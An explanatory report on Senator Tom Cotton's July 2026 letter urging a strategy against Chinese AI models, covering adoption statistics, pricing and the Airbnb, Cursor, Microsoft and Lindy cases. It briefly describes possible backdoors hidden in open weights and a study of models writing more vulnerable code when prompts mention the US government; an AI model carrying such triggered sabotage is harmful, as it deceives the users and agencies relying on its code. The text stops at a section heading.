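# Senator Tom Cotton's July 2026 call for a coordinated strategy against Chinese AI models

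## What Senator Cotton asked for in July 2026

On July 29, 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter that American companies were coming to rely on Chinese artificial intelligence models. He asked for strict export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines, a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models, and federal encouragement for American models that anyone can download and adapt. His office released the two-page letter the next day as *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026), with the subheading "Combat Communist China's AI Diffusion Strategy". Diffusion means the spread of AI use among companies, institutions and countries, not the invention of better systems.

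Cotton chairs the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and sits on the Armed Services, Joint Economic, and Energy and Natural Resources committees. None of these posts lets him instruct a cabinet secretary, so the letter is only a request. His seat on Armed Services may matter most, because that committee drafts the yearly defense policy bill, which Congress has already used to restrict federal contractors' use of Huawei equipment.

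### Open weights, closed models and hosting

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, so customers can use these closed models only through the developer's own product or a paid connection to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the code and training data. Most models loosely called "open" come with weights only.

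A company that trains such a model further on its own data produces a derivative model, which may carry a new name and an American brand even though a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou did most of the training.

Hosting a model means running it on particular servers, and the host can be a different company from the developer. For example, Axios reported in *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026) that Microsoft had adapted V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and was considering it as a cheaper option inside Copilot Cowork, an assistant that carries out office tasks. Microsoft would run the model entirely on Azure, its own cloud, and customers' data would stay there. That arrangement addresses the fear that American data will flow to China, but not the fear that something is wrong with the weights themselves. Much of the argument over Cotton's letter depends on which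 of these fears people have in mind.

American firms use Chinese models because they are cheaper. Developers and hosts charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. Luong put the blended price per million tokens in January 2026 at $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and $1.20 for Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The two models had the same score on a composite index of ability. The difference is trivial for a single question, but an agent, a model that works through a long task in many steps, can use millions of tokens. A job of 20 million tokens would cost about $96 at the first price and $24 at the second. The founder of Lindy, an American startup with over two dozen employees, said in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that the company had spent more on Anthropic's models than on payroll. In June 2026 he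 announced that it had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4, which he said was ten times cheaper.

### The case Cotton made, and the sources he gave

Cotton began by acknowledging that the United States leads in "the most cutting edge, closed models". But he wrote that recent Chinese progress "highlights alarming gaps", citing in his first footnote a July 7, 2026 CNBC article on Chinese models and costs. He is less concerned with who builds the best models than with whose models others build on. He fears foreign customers will depend on Chinese suppliers, and wants them to use American models because with those "we can set standards, norms, and dependencies".

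Cotton wrote that customers who want lower costs and more flexibility increasingly use Chinese models as a "good enough" substitute for closed American ones, and that nearly 80% of American startups build applications on Chinese models. His second footnote cites Luong's paper for the figure, which Luong attributes to one venture capitalist's "rough estimate".

His examples among larger companies were Airbnb's customer service chatbot, which runs on Alibaba's Qwen, and the coding agent of the San Francisco startup Cursor, which he described as Kimi-based. Footnote 3 cites The Wire China's *Cheap and open source Chinese AI models are taking off* (2025). That article reports Airbnb's choice, citing its chief executive. On Cursor, it reports only industry speculation about a Chinese base model and does not name Kimi, so it does not support Cotton's claim. Cotton was still right, because Cursor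 later admitted that it had built a new coding model on Kimi, according to a TechCrunch report that the venture investor Tunguz cites.

Cotton was most worried about Cursor, whose tools "defense primes" use to write software for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Defense primes are the large companies that contract directly with the department. He added that Chinese models write worse and more vulnerable code "when the user is American", citing in footnote 4 *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, a study by Booz Allen, a consultancy that is itself a major federal contractor. Booz Allen tested prompts that mentioned the US government, a narrower condition than having an American user. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models tested, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around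 Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, which weakens the study as support for his concern about Cursor's Kimi-based product.

Cotton wrote that Microsoft, "one of the largest federal IT vendors", was considering DeepSeek, as Axios had reported in the article he cited in footnote 5.

The last of his factual claims has no footnote. "Backdoors may be embedded into open weight Chinese models," he wrote, "and auditing produces limited assurances." A backdoor is behavior that someone has deliberately hidden in a model and that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Cotton did not assert that anyone had found one, but much of his case depends on the possibility, because a backdoor would be part of the weights and so would be present on any server that ran the model. If the danger were only that Chinese companies collect American data, a rule about hosting would address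 it, and Microsoft's plan would already comply.

### The three recommendations and Lutnick's power over each

Cotton first asked for "strict export controls on advanced compute and semiconductor manufacturing equipment". He wanted them to keep China from reaching the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day, and to limit its capacity to serve customers worldwide. Models need chips both for training and each time someone uses them. Open weights make the second goal somewhat harder to achieve. A shortage of chips in China restricts what Moonshot can host, but once Moonshot has published a model's weights, an American or Singaporean cloud company can host the model on its own chips.

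The Commerce Department, which received this request, administers export controls on chips and keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that nobody may supply with controlled American technology without a license. It added Z.ai, one of the leading Chinese developers of open models, in January 2025. *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), a release from Cotton's office dated October 31, 2025, describes an earlier letter to Lutnick about the smuggling of controlled chips through Malaysia. In March 2026, according to *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026), Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga asked Commerce to start applying parts of their Chip Security Act, a bill against the diversion of chips, without waiting for Congress to pass it. Lutnick defended his record to a Senate committee that April, according to Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite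 Chinese demand* (2026): "We are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance."

Cotton's second recommendation, on use inside the United States, was to extend existing federal prohibitions to more Chinese models and to "enact a government-wide ban on contractor use". He wrote that the Department of War already bars DeepSeek for its staff and contractors, and that other agencies have blocked access internally. Lutnick can set policy inside his own department but cannot impose these restrictions across the government alone. The Department of War, the General Services Administration and NASA jointly issue the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchasing, and Congress can write a ban into law. Lutnick could help mainly by advocating for them within an administration that was still arguing over how far to restrict Chinese models.

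The proposed ban covers federal agencies and the companies that sell to them. It would not apply to private companies with no federal business, so Lindy could keep sending its traffic to DeepSeek. Commerce can separately forbid private transactions in technology from countries the government considers adversaries, as it did in 2024 with the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, but Cotton did not ask Lutnick to use that power. He expected the contractor ban to influence other companies indirectly, by showing that the government "will not accept the risks of Chinese AI" and by sending a "demand signal" for American alternatives.

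Cotton did not define the ban's terms, so it is hard to tell how much it would cover, even among contractors. He did not specify whether a derivative such as Cursor's agent counts as a Chinese model, though his main example suggests he meant it to. He also did not specify whether a contractor would have to give up Chinese models throughout its business or only in its government work. Microsoft could sell DeepSeek to private customers and keep its federal contracts only under the narrower reading.

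Finally, Cotton recommended that the government "actively nurture an open AI ecosystem in the U.S." to rival China's. He named no program, budget or responsible agency. The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models, but large new spending would need Congress. Cotton predicted that customers at home and abroad "will prefer an American option" but offered no evidence. He accepted their complaint about price and closed by asking for a range of American models, with the strongest for defense, critical infrastructure and advanced science, and cheaper ones for work "where price may be more important than raw capability". Without those cheaper models, his contractor ban would mostly raise contractors' costs.

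### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

A year earlier, on August 1, 2025, seven Republican senators had written to Lutnick about DeepSeek: Ted Budd, Bill Cassidy, John Cornyn, Marsha Blackburn, Jon Husted, John Curtis and Todd Young. Cotton was not among them. In the copy from Senator Young's office (2025), the senators cited press reports that American officials had accused DeepSeek of aiding China's military and passing user information to Beijing's surveillance apparatus. They also cited a security company's discovery of an exposed DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories. They compared DeepSeek to Huawei, which had sold its equipment widely before Congress paid billions of dollars to remove it from American telephone networks.

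The seven asked Lutnick four things:

- what threats arise when applications send the data they collect to servers in China;
- whether DeepSeek or other Chinese open-source models feed American data to the Chinese military, or to companies tied to it or to the surveillance apparatus;
- how Commerce would use CAISI to investigate harm from applications that developers build on DeepSeek's R1 and similar models;
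- whether Chinese developers had improperly obtained controlled chips or broken the terms of use of American models.

They wanted an investigation and a briefing, while Cotton, a year later, wanted prohibitions. Half of the 2025 questions were about data leaving the country. Cotton did not raise data collection and instead wrote about American products that contain Chinese weights. In the months between, CAISI published a report on Chinese models. According to The Wire China, CAISI warned of security risks and found that the growing use of Chinese models was reducing American developers' lead.

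A new model made the subject urgent in July 2026. On July 16 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and promised to publish them by July 27. In its launch post, Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed the strongest closed models at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, but claimed that it beat the others in its tests. Demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and within days the company stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. *Meet the American techies* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) describes early American users such as the chief technology officer of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, who had switched to K3 for much of his daily work.

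The US government reacted to Moonshot's K3 before the model's weights were out. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that on July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The next day, Chan and O'Brien write, the administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" methods to build K3 from Anthropic's Fable, though it did not say the methods were necessarily illegal. Beijing has rejected the wider accusations of illicit distillation as groundless. On July 24 a group of American companies including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia published an open letter in favor of open models.

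Moonshot released K3's weights on July 27, two days before Cotton wrote. In a statement that the financial site Wallstreetcn carried as *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), the company announced that everyone could now download K3 and deploy it for internal development or in products for end users. The download was 1.56 terabytes, far more than any single AI chip holds in memory, so in practice most users would rent K3 from a host. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) counted seven hosts already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

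Willison also read K3's license, which restricts some commercial use. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. A large American cloud company could therefore need a contract with a Chinese firm even if it hosted K3 in the United States. Cotton did not name K3, and his five sources are all about earlier models or about costs, but the problem he described to Lutnick had grown considerably in the two weeks before he wrote.

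### The response

Cotton gave the letter first to the news site Semafor, which reported in *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* that the Commerce Department did not return a request for comment. The Indian news agency IANS followed on July 31 with *US senator warns on Chinese AI models* (2026), which introduced the phrase "coordinated strategy" for what Cotton had called a "coordinated, multi-pronged approach". No public reply from Lutnick or his department is known.

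Cotton's relations with Lutnick got worse in the autumn. In an interview that The Wall Street Journal published on November 20, 2026, he accused Lutnick of ignoring more than a year of warnings about the smuggling of American chips to China. Faisal (2026), in *Top Republican Senator Says Lutnick Ignored His Warnings on AI Chips*, quotes him as saying that if Lutnick wanted his support, "perhaps he should have responded to my many letters". Those letters were about companies suspected of diverting chips, so it is unclear from the remark whether Lutnick answered the July letter privately. President Trump said he still backed Lutnick.

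## Measures of how widely American companies use Chinese models

Cotton claimed that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. An investor first gave that number in 2025, when it was probably three to five times too high. The evidence for 2026 is better, but estimates range from about 6% to 63% depending on whether the source counts tokens, paying customers, dollars or downloads.

### The 80% estimate

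Luong took the number from an Economist article of August 21, 2025, which quoted Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *On China's open source AI trajectory*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes him: "I'd say 80% chance [they are] using a Chinese open-source model." What the figure measures depends on who "they" are. The essay interprets "they" as companies in Casado's portfolio, and cites the remark to support the view that most American startups begin with Chinese models.

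Casado later said that he had meant a smaller group. By his account, 20 to 30% of the startups that pitch to his firm run open models at all, and about 80% of those use a Chinese one. Multiplying the two gives the share of all applicants that use Chinese models:

- at the low end, 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, or 16%;
- at the high end, 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, or 24%.

That is between one in six and one in four. Other people dropped the condition "if they run an open model" when they repeated the number. Luong applied it to US startups in general but warned that it was rough. Cotton left out the warning and wrote "one report estimates", which makes the number sound like a survey result, although it came from a remark to a journalist.

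The corrected range of 16 to 24% is weak evidence too. It is one investor's impression of the companies that approached one firm, which are more likely to be building AI products than the average new American business. The estimate is also old, and may have been too low by the time Cotton wrote, because American companies' use of Chinese models rose steeply in the first half of 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of startups since the estimate was made.

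### Traffic on OpenRouter

The most quoted figures for 2026 come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers use models from dozens of companies through one account. OpenRouter passes each request to a host that runs the chosen model, so it can count how many tokens each model handles. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study that Andreessen Horowitz published with OpenRouter, reports that over 5 million developers use the marketplace and can choose from more than 300 models.

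CNBC obtained figures for OpenRouter's American corporate customers alone. According to Quartz's summary, these companies sent 4.5% of their tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025 and more than 30% in every week from February 8, 2026, with a peak of 46%. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* (Park, 2026) dates the CNBC article to July 7, so it appears to be the one in Cotton's first footnote. If so, a source Cotton cited contained a better figure than the 80%.

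The share then rose further. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* ("Nearly 60%, triple the start of the year! US companies' use of Chinese models surges") reported a record of about 58% in mid-July, after a brief rise to 63% in the first week of the month. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, citing Bloomberg, gave roughly 60%. These figures are not fully consistent. After a week at 63%, 58% could be a record only if it is an average over a longer period, and a rise from at most 46% to 63% within days would be remarkable. CNBC and the later reports may have grouped customers or models differently, but they agree on the direction and roughly on the size of the change.

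More recent reports cover OpenRouter's customers worldwide. The news service Yicai publishes weekly totals. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) covers a week in September, and its *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) covers one in late November.

| Period | Customers | Chinese models' share of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
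| First half of 2025 | US companies | 4.5% | Quartz |
| Weekly, February 8 to early July 2026 | US companies | Over 30%, peak 46% | Quartz |
| First week of July 2026 | US companies | 63% | Wallstreetcn |
| Mid-July 2026 | US companies | About 58% | Wallstreetcn |
| September 7–13, 2026 | Worldwide | At least 48% | Yicai Global |
| November 16–22, 2026 | Worldwide | At least 53% | Yicai Global |

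The last two rows are minimums because Yicai seems to assign a nationality only to the most popular models. In the September week, it counted 61.2 trillion of 127 trillion tokens as Chinese and 21.8 trillion as American, leaving about a third unassigned. The November figure covers only the six Chinese models in the top nine, which together accounted for 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens. OpenRouter's annual study, *State of AI 2026* (2026), provides a rough upper limit, since it found that open-weight models of every nationality accounted for 78% of tokens in the week of November 23. Apart from any closed Chinese models, the worldwide Chinese share in late November was therefore between 53% and 78%.

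OpenRouter attributes this rise in 2026 to two developments. Agents' share of tokens grew from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026, and open-weight models became good enough to do agents' work. Low prices alone do not explain the rise. In an earlier study that MIT Sloan describes, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models handled nearly 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, even though open models cost 87% less to run and reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release.

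### Why OpenRouter's share differs from the whole market's

OpenRouter's customers are people who were likely to try cheap models anyway. A company that wants to compare Kimi with DeepSeek and switch when the price changes has good reason to use a marketplace like OpenRouter. A company that uses only Claude has little need of one, because it can buy directly from Anthropic or through its usual cloud provider, and its employees may have ordinary subscriptions. None of that use goes through OpenRouter, and the company itself warns that it "isn't the whole market".

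OpenRouter is also a fairly small business. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimated its revenue at an annual rate of $140 million in July 2026. Asplund, who writes for the research firm Sacra, distinguishes token marketplaces like OpenRouter from the gateways that large enterprises run behind their own firewalls. A gateway is software that directs a company's requests to different models and tracks them. Banks and defense contractors are more likely to use these gateways, so OpenRouter's figures are a poor guide to model use at the companies that Cotton's contractor ban would affect.

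Counting tokens also gives heavy users much more weight than light ones. In October 2026, the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from a person, according to OpenRouter. One company that sends 1,000 agent requests therefore uses about as many tokens as 24 companies that each send 1,000 chat requests. If the first company uses DeepSeek and the other 24 use Claude, Chinese models process about half of the tokens, but only 4% of the companies use them. Much of an agent's traffic is also repetition, because the agent resends its instructions, files and earlier results to the model at each step, and the token count includes them every time.

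Some errors in OpenRouter's data understate the use of Chinese models. The data leaves out companies that download Qwen and run it on their own machines, or that rent Kimi directly from another host. It also leaves out people who unknowingly use a Chinese model inside an American-branded product.

The share also does not measure how much data goes to China. WNYC, a New York public radio station, reported that many users of Chinese models access them through paid hosts such as OpenRouter and Featherless to keep their data in the United States.

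### Shares of spending and of paying customers

Open models have a far smaller share of spending than of tokens. On OpenRouter, closed models received nearly three-quarters of spending in 2026, even as open models came to handle most of the traffic. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway for software already in use by customers. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported that open-weight models had 56% of tokens on that gateway in August but only 14% of estimated spending. The figures for open models include American and European ones, so the Chinese share of spending must be lower still.

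Larger companies may spend even less on open models. *Everyone is wrong about open source AI in the enterprise*, by the customer-service startup Decagon, put open models at 11% of enterprises' spending on language models, down from 19% a year earlier. Decagon runs about 90% of its work on open models and says most fast-growing application companies do the same, so startups may rely on them more than established companies do. But this drop in share does not prove that enterprises used open models less. If a model's price halves and a company uses 50% more of it, the company still spends a quarter less on it.

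Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reported that open-weight models were gaining ground among companies that use the data platform Databricks, whose index draws on more than 10,000 organizations. In its breakdown of open-weight use for November 2026, Databricks names only three developers, Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Moonshot, all of them Chinese, and groups the rest under "other". Casado's 80% was a guess about which open model a company picks once it has decided to use one, and on that narrower question he may well have been right.

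Counting customers gives the lowest figure. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to American businesses, can see which AI suppliers its customers pay. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported from Ramp's data that 6.1% of businesses buying AI paid for a model-serving platform in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. These platforms host open models, including Chinese ones. A November update by Ramp's economist, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), has no newer figure for these platforms.

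The 6.1% is a share of businesses that pay for AI, and many businesses don't. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) put the share of businesses paying for AI at just over half in September, and Kharazian put it at 56.8% in October. If about 55% paid for AI in July, the platforms' customers made up about 3.4% (0.061 × 0.55) of all the businesses in Ramp's data.

Neither percentage is a count of companies using Chinese models. Some customers of serving platforms run only American models such as Meta's Llama, which makes the figure too high. But it leaves out businesses that pay for DeepSeek through a large cloud company's general bill, use Kimi inside a coding product, or run Qwen on their own hardware, and these could easily outnumber the first group. The sample is also biased. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* ("OpenAI is outpacing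 Anthropic among business users"), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, notes that Ramp's more than 70,000 companies lean toward technology and that large enterprises mostly manage their spending through other providers.

Ramp's data are more useful for judging whether businesses are replacing American models with Chinese ones. Through October, businesses mostly were not doing so. The share paying Anthropic rose from 43.5% in July to 44.8% in October, and the share paying OpenAI rose from 39.7% to 40.6%. Nolan reported that Kharazian told readers in the summer that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company. For now, most businesses that adopt a serving platform seem to be adding a supplier, and a complete switch like Lindy's is unusual.

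Chinese models could also have few customers but process many tokens, because AI spending is very concentrated. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in Ramp's data. If a few dozen of those companies moved their agents to DeepSeek, the 6.1% figure would hardly change, but the token figures would jump and OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a good deal of revenue.

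### Downloads from Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main website for publishing and downloading model weights. Luong cites data from the ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, showing that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads there in August 2025. Between November 8 and December 8, 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models with more than three billion parameters were Chinese. By the end of the year, developers had uploaded over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, more than for any Western model family.

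Chinese models' lead in downloads was narrow at first. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead*, a developer site's compilation of figures from other sources, gives 17.1% of downloads for Chinese models and 15.8% for American ones, with the remaining two-thirds going to everyone else. It also puts Qwen's total at more than a billion downloads by January 2026. The evidence for later months covers model releases rather than downloads. Nolan reported in August that Hugging Face had found that the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese lab in almost every month of 2026.

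Downloads are the weakest of these measures for Cotton's purposes. They are counted worldwide, so a rise could come entirely from users in India or China. An automated testing system may download the same file hundreds of times without anyone using the model, and a hosting company can download Kimi once and serve it to thousands of customers. Shares of downloads also leave out the models that American companies spend most on, such as GPT-6 and Claude, because nobody can download them.

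The most downloaded model in Luong's late-2025 count was a small ByteDance model that writes captions for videos, itself a derivative of Qwen. A business might well use it alongside Claude. Hugging Face data is a good measure of which models other developers build on, because derivatives usually name their base model. In late 2025, developers were uploading derivatives of Chinese models at nearly twice the rate of derivatives of American ones, which bears on Cotton's worry about "dependencies".

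### The price gap

How much a company saves by using a Chinese model depends on which models it compares. Justin Summerville, a data specialist at OpenRouter, said that Chinese open models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Quartz.

List prices are a poor guide to actual bills, because hosts give large discounts for text that a model has recently processed. They keep such text in a cache, a temporary store, and on OpenRouter an ordinary input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one. Agents benefit most, since they keep sending the same material. It is possible to estimate what customers really paid in November 2026 from figures in OpenRouter's study:

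1. Agents paid 12 cents per million tokens. They accounted for 79% of tokens and 54% of spending, so the average over all users was 12 × 0.79 ÷ 0.54, or about 17.6 cents.
2. Closed models took about 75% of spending for 27% of tokens. Their average price was 17.6 × 0.75 ÷ 0.27, or about 49 cents.
3. Open-weight models took the other 25% of spending for 73% of tokens. Their average was 17.6 × 0.25 ÷ 0.73, or about 6 cents.

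A company whose agents make 100,000 requests a month, at the average of 86,200 tokens each, would use 8.62 billion tokens. Its monthly bill would be about $4,200 at the closed models' average price and about $520 at the open models' average, a saving of 88%. The dollar amounts are rough because they combine figures from slightly different weeks and because the average prices include chats, which cost more per token than agents' work. The ratio of about eight to one is more reliable, and it falls within Summerville's range.

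But these averages compare different kinds of model as well as different suppliers. Customers pay for the strongest closed models for difficult tasks and use small open ones for simple, high-volume work. The price gap is smaller between models of similar ability. The two models Luong compared in January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, differed in price by a factor of four. In August, Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted* (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on an ability index and cost 60% less per task, a factor of two and a half.

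The Luna comparison came just after OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80%. If the cost of a task fell in proportion, Luna had been about twelve times as expensive as DeepSeek before the cut. That one cut closed most of the gap, which suggests that part of the Chinese price advantage will last only until American developers choose to match it. They have been under pressure to do so. The average price per million tokens in Ramp's data fell 21% in one month in the autumn, according to Kharazian.

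The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported that an automated code review cost Uber 30 cents with the most expensive open model it used, 50 cents with the cheapest frontier model and $2.50 with the most expensive frontier model. At those prices, switching to the open model would save 40% for a company using the cheapest American frontier model and 88% for one using the most expensive.

Chinese models also differ greatly in price. Z.ai charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for its GLM-5.3-Flash in August, Nolan wrote. Moonshot charged $3 and $15 for Kimi K3 at its release. About 99% of agents' tokens are input, so at those list prices, with no discount for caching, the 8.62 billion tokens would cost about $1,300 with the Z.ai model and $26,900 with K3. That twentyfold difference is larger than the average difference between closed and open models.

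These savings would be small for most American businesses. The median company in Kharazian's October data spent $16.32 per employee on AI that month. At that rate, a business with 100 employees would pay about $1,600 and could save at most about $1,400 by cutting its bill 88%. In the top 1% of companies, the median was $10,200 per employee, so a business of the same size would pay about $1 million a month and could save nearly $900,000. Kharazian describes this top group as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. They have by far the strongest reason to try Chinese models. They are also the sort of company that pitches to Andreessen Horowitz, which helps explain why an investor there would see so much more use of Chinese models than Ramp does.

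## Airbnb, Cursor and Microsoft as examples of adoption

Two of the three companies that Cotton named to Lutnick had certainly put Chinese models into their products. Airbnb runs Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi. Microsoft had only told a reporter that it was exploring DeepSeek.

Most of the public detail about Airbnb and Cursor comes from a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, chaired respectively by Republicans Andrew Garbarino of New York and John Moolenaar of Michigan. The committees published their findings on November 20 as *Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), after seven months of document requests, briefings and closed-door meetings.

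### Airbnb's customer service

Airbnb used Qwen to build a customer service agent that it launched in 2025. That October, its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that he also called it "fast and cheap".

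Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States and later gave House investigators figures on their use. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Cotton was right about the chatbot, but Qwen writes about three times as many summaries, which may include complaints from guests who telephone Airbnb instead of using the chatbot.

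Airbnb told the committees that it had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. A service provider owns the servers that run the model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so any fee for running it presumably goes to that provider. A count of American companies that pay Alibaba for Qwen would therefore exclude Airbnb. Airbnb has no known plan to replace Qwen.

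### Cursor and Composer 2

Cursor is a program for writing software with the help of an AI model that reads and changes the developer's code. On March 19, 2026, Anysphere released Composer 2, its own model for Cursor, and advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence" at roughly a tenth of the running cost of leading American models. It described its method as "continued pre-training of a base model combined with reinforcement learning", which means it trained an existing model on more data and then by trial and error, rewarding successful attempts. Anysphere did not name the existing model.

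Within hours, an independent developer examining the traffic between Cursor and its servers found an internal label that pointed to Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released in January. Anysphere then confirmed the connection, and co-founder Aman Sanger said it had been "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". The chairmen recounted this, mostly from press coverage, in the committees' letter to Anysphere (2026), and asked for the company's communications about running Kimi with Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models. That suggests American hosting, but it does not establish where all of Cursor's data goes.

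Anysphere's confirmation covered Composer 2. The Wire China article that Cotton cited came out in November 2025, four months before that release, so its speculation must have been about an earlier Cursor model. Composer 2's origin does not establish what the earlier model was built on.

Cotton's main concern was that prime defense contractors use Cursor to write military software. His sentence making this claim cites only the Booz Allen study, which covers the code that models write, not which tools contractors buy. The claim is still plausible. Cursor has more than a million daily users, and more than half of the Fortune 500 have adopted it, according to the committees' letter. Several of the largest defense contractors are in the Fortune 500. But Cursor lets customers choose models from American developers, so a contractor can use Cursor without using Composer 2. No public evidence shows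 whether any prime contractor has used Composer 2 for military work.

The committees were more cautious than Cotton on this point. They asked Anysphere to determine how far defense and export-control rules allowed customers to use Cursor, and noted that its public materials did not mention a FedRAMP authorization, the federal government's security approval for cloud services. A contractor that follows the rules has good reason to keep controlled defense information out of a tool without that approval. The remaining risk comes from contractors who ignore the rules and from ordinary code that later ends up in a military system.

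SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, and the two now work together on SpaceX's Grok models, according to Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. Faisal also quotes the House report, in which Cursor's developer, Anysphere, told the committees that it planned to "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. The wording suggests that Anysphere was probably still using them at the time. It is unclear which base models Cursor's newest releases use.

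The promise is weak because Anysphere could explore a phase-out and then decide against it. If it drops Kimi, it will be hard to tell whether Congress or the new owner was responsible, since a company that develops its own models has little commercial reason to keep building on Moonshot's.

### Microsoft's Copilot Cowork

Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, built on Anthropic's technology, on March 9, 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic's AI*). On June 16 it made the assistant available worldwide, offered a choice of models and began charging by use on top of the ordinary Copilot license (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing*). Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, told Axios the same day that some users ran hundreds of tasks a week. After testing, the company concluded that it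 could not offer unlimited use.

Microsoft's plan was less definite than Cotton described. The company told Axios that it was exploring a version of DeepSeek V4 "or another open-source model", so it had not yet decided to use a Chinese one. The model would have been optional for customers. Microsoft said it had trained the model further and added safeguards, partly to reduce bias, and expected to announce its choice within weeks.

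The June report was six weeks old when Cotton wrote, and it is unclear what Microsoft eventually chose. The case shows that a large federal supplier was willing to consider a Chinese model and to say so publicly, but not that it adopted one.

### Lindy's switch from Claude to DeepSeek

Lindy, which Cotton's letter does not mention, is a clearer example of a company choosing a Chinese model to save money. It sells AI assistants that manage customers' email and calendars, and it originally used Anthropic's Claude. Its founder, Flo Crivello, told NPR that moving everything to DeepSeek V4 had saved the company millions of dollars. He said the bill fell to a tenth of what it had been, and he called the switch "a very, very simple business decision".

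These are Crivello's own figures, and he has good reason to defend the move. But they are consistent with the price gap between closed and open models on OpenRouter. The supplier also costs more than the company's payroll, which is hard for a business of two dozen people to ignore.

The same calculation can favor American models. Jon Gordner, who runs a new startup called Comment.io, told NPR for the same story that a cheaper model would not be worth it if his company then spent two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes. He was buying American models through monthly subscriptions, which offer tokens at a large discount, and expects to look at Chinese models when the discounts end. A company like Lindy, which runs a model for thousands of customers' inboxes or calendars, usually has to pay for each token, so it faces the full price much sooner.

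NPR did not report where Lindy runs DeepSeek. The location matters more for Lindy than for most companies because Lindy handles people's email, which contains much of what they would least want a foreign government to read.

### How hosting location changes the risk to data

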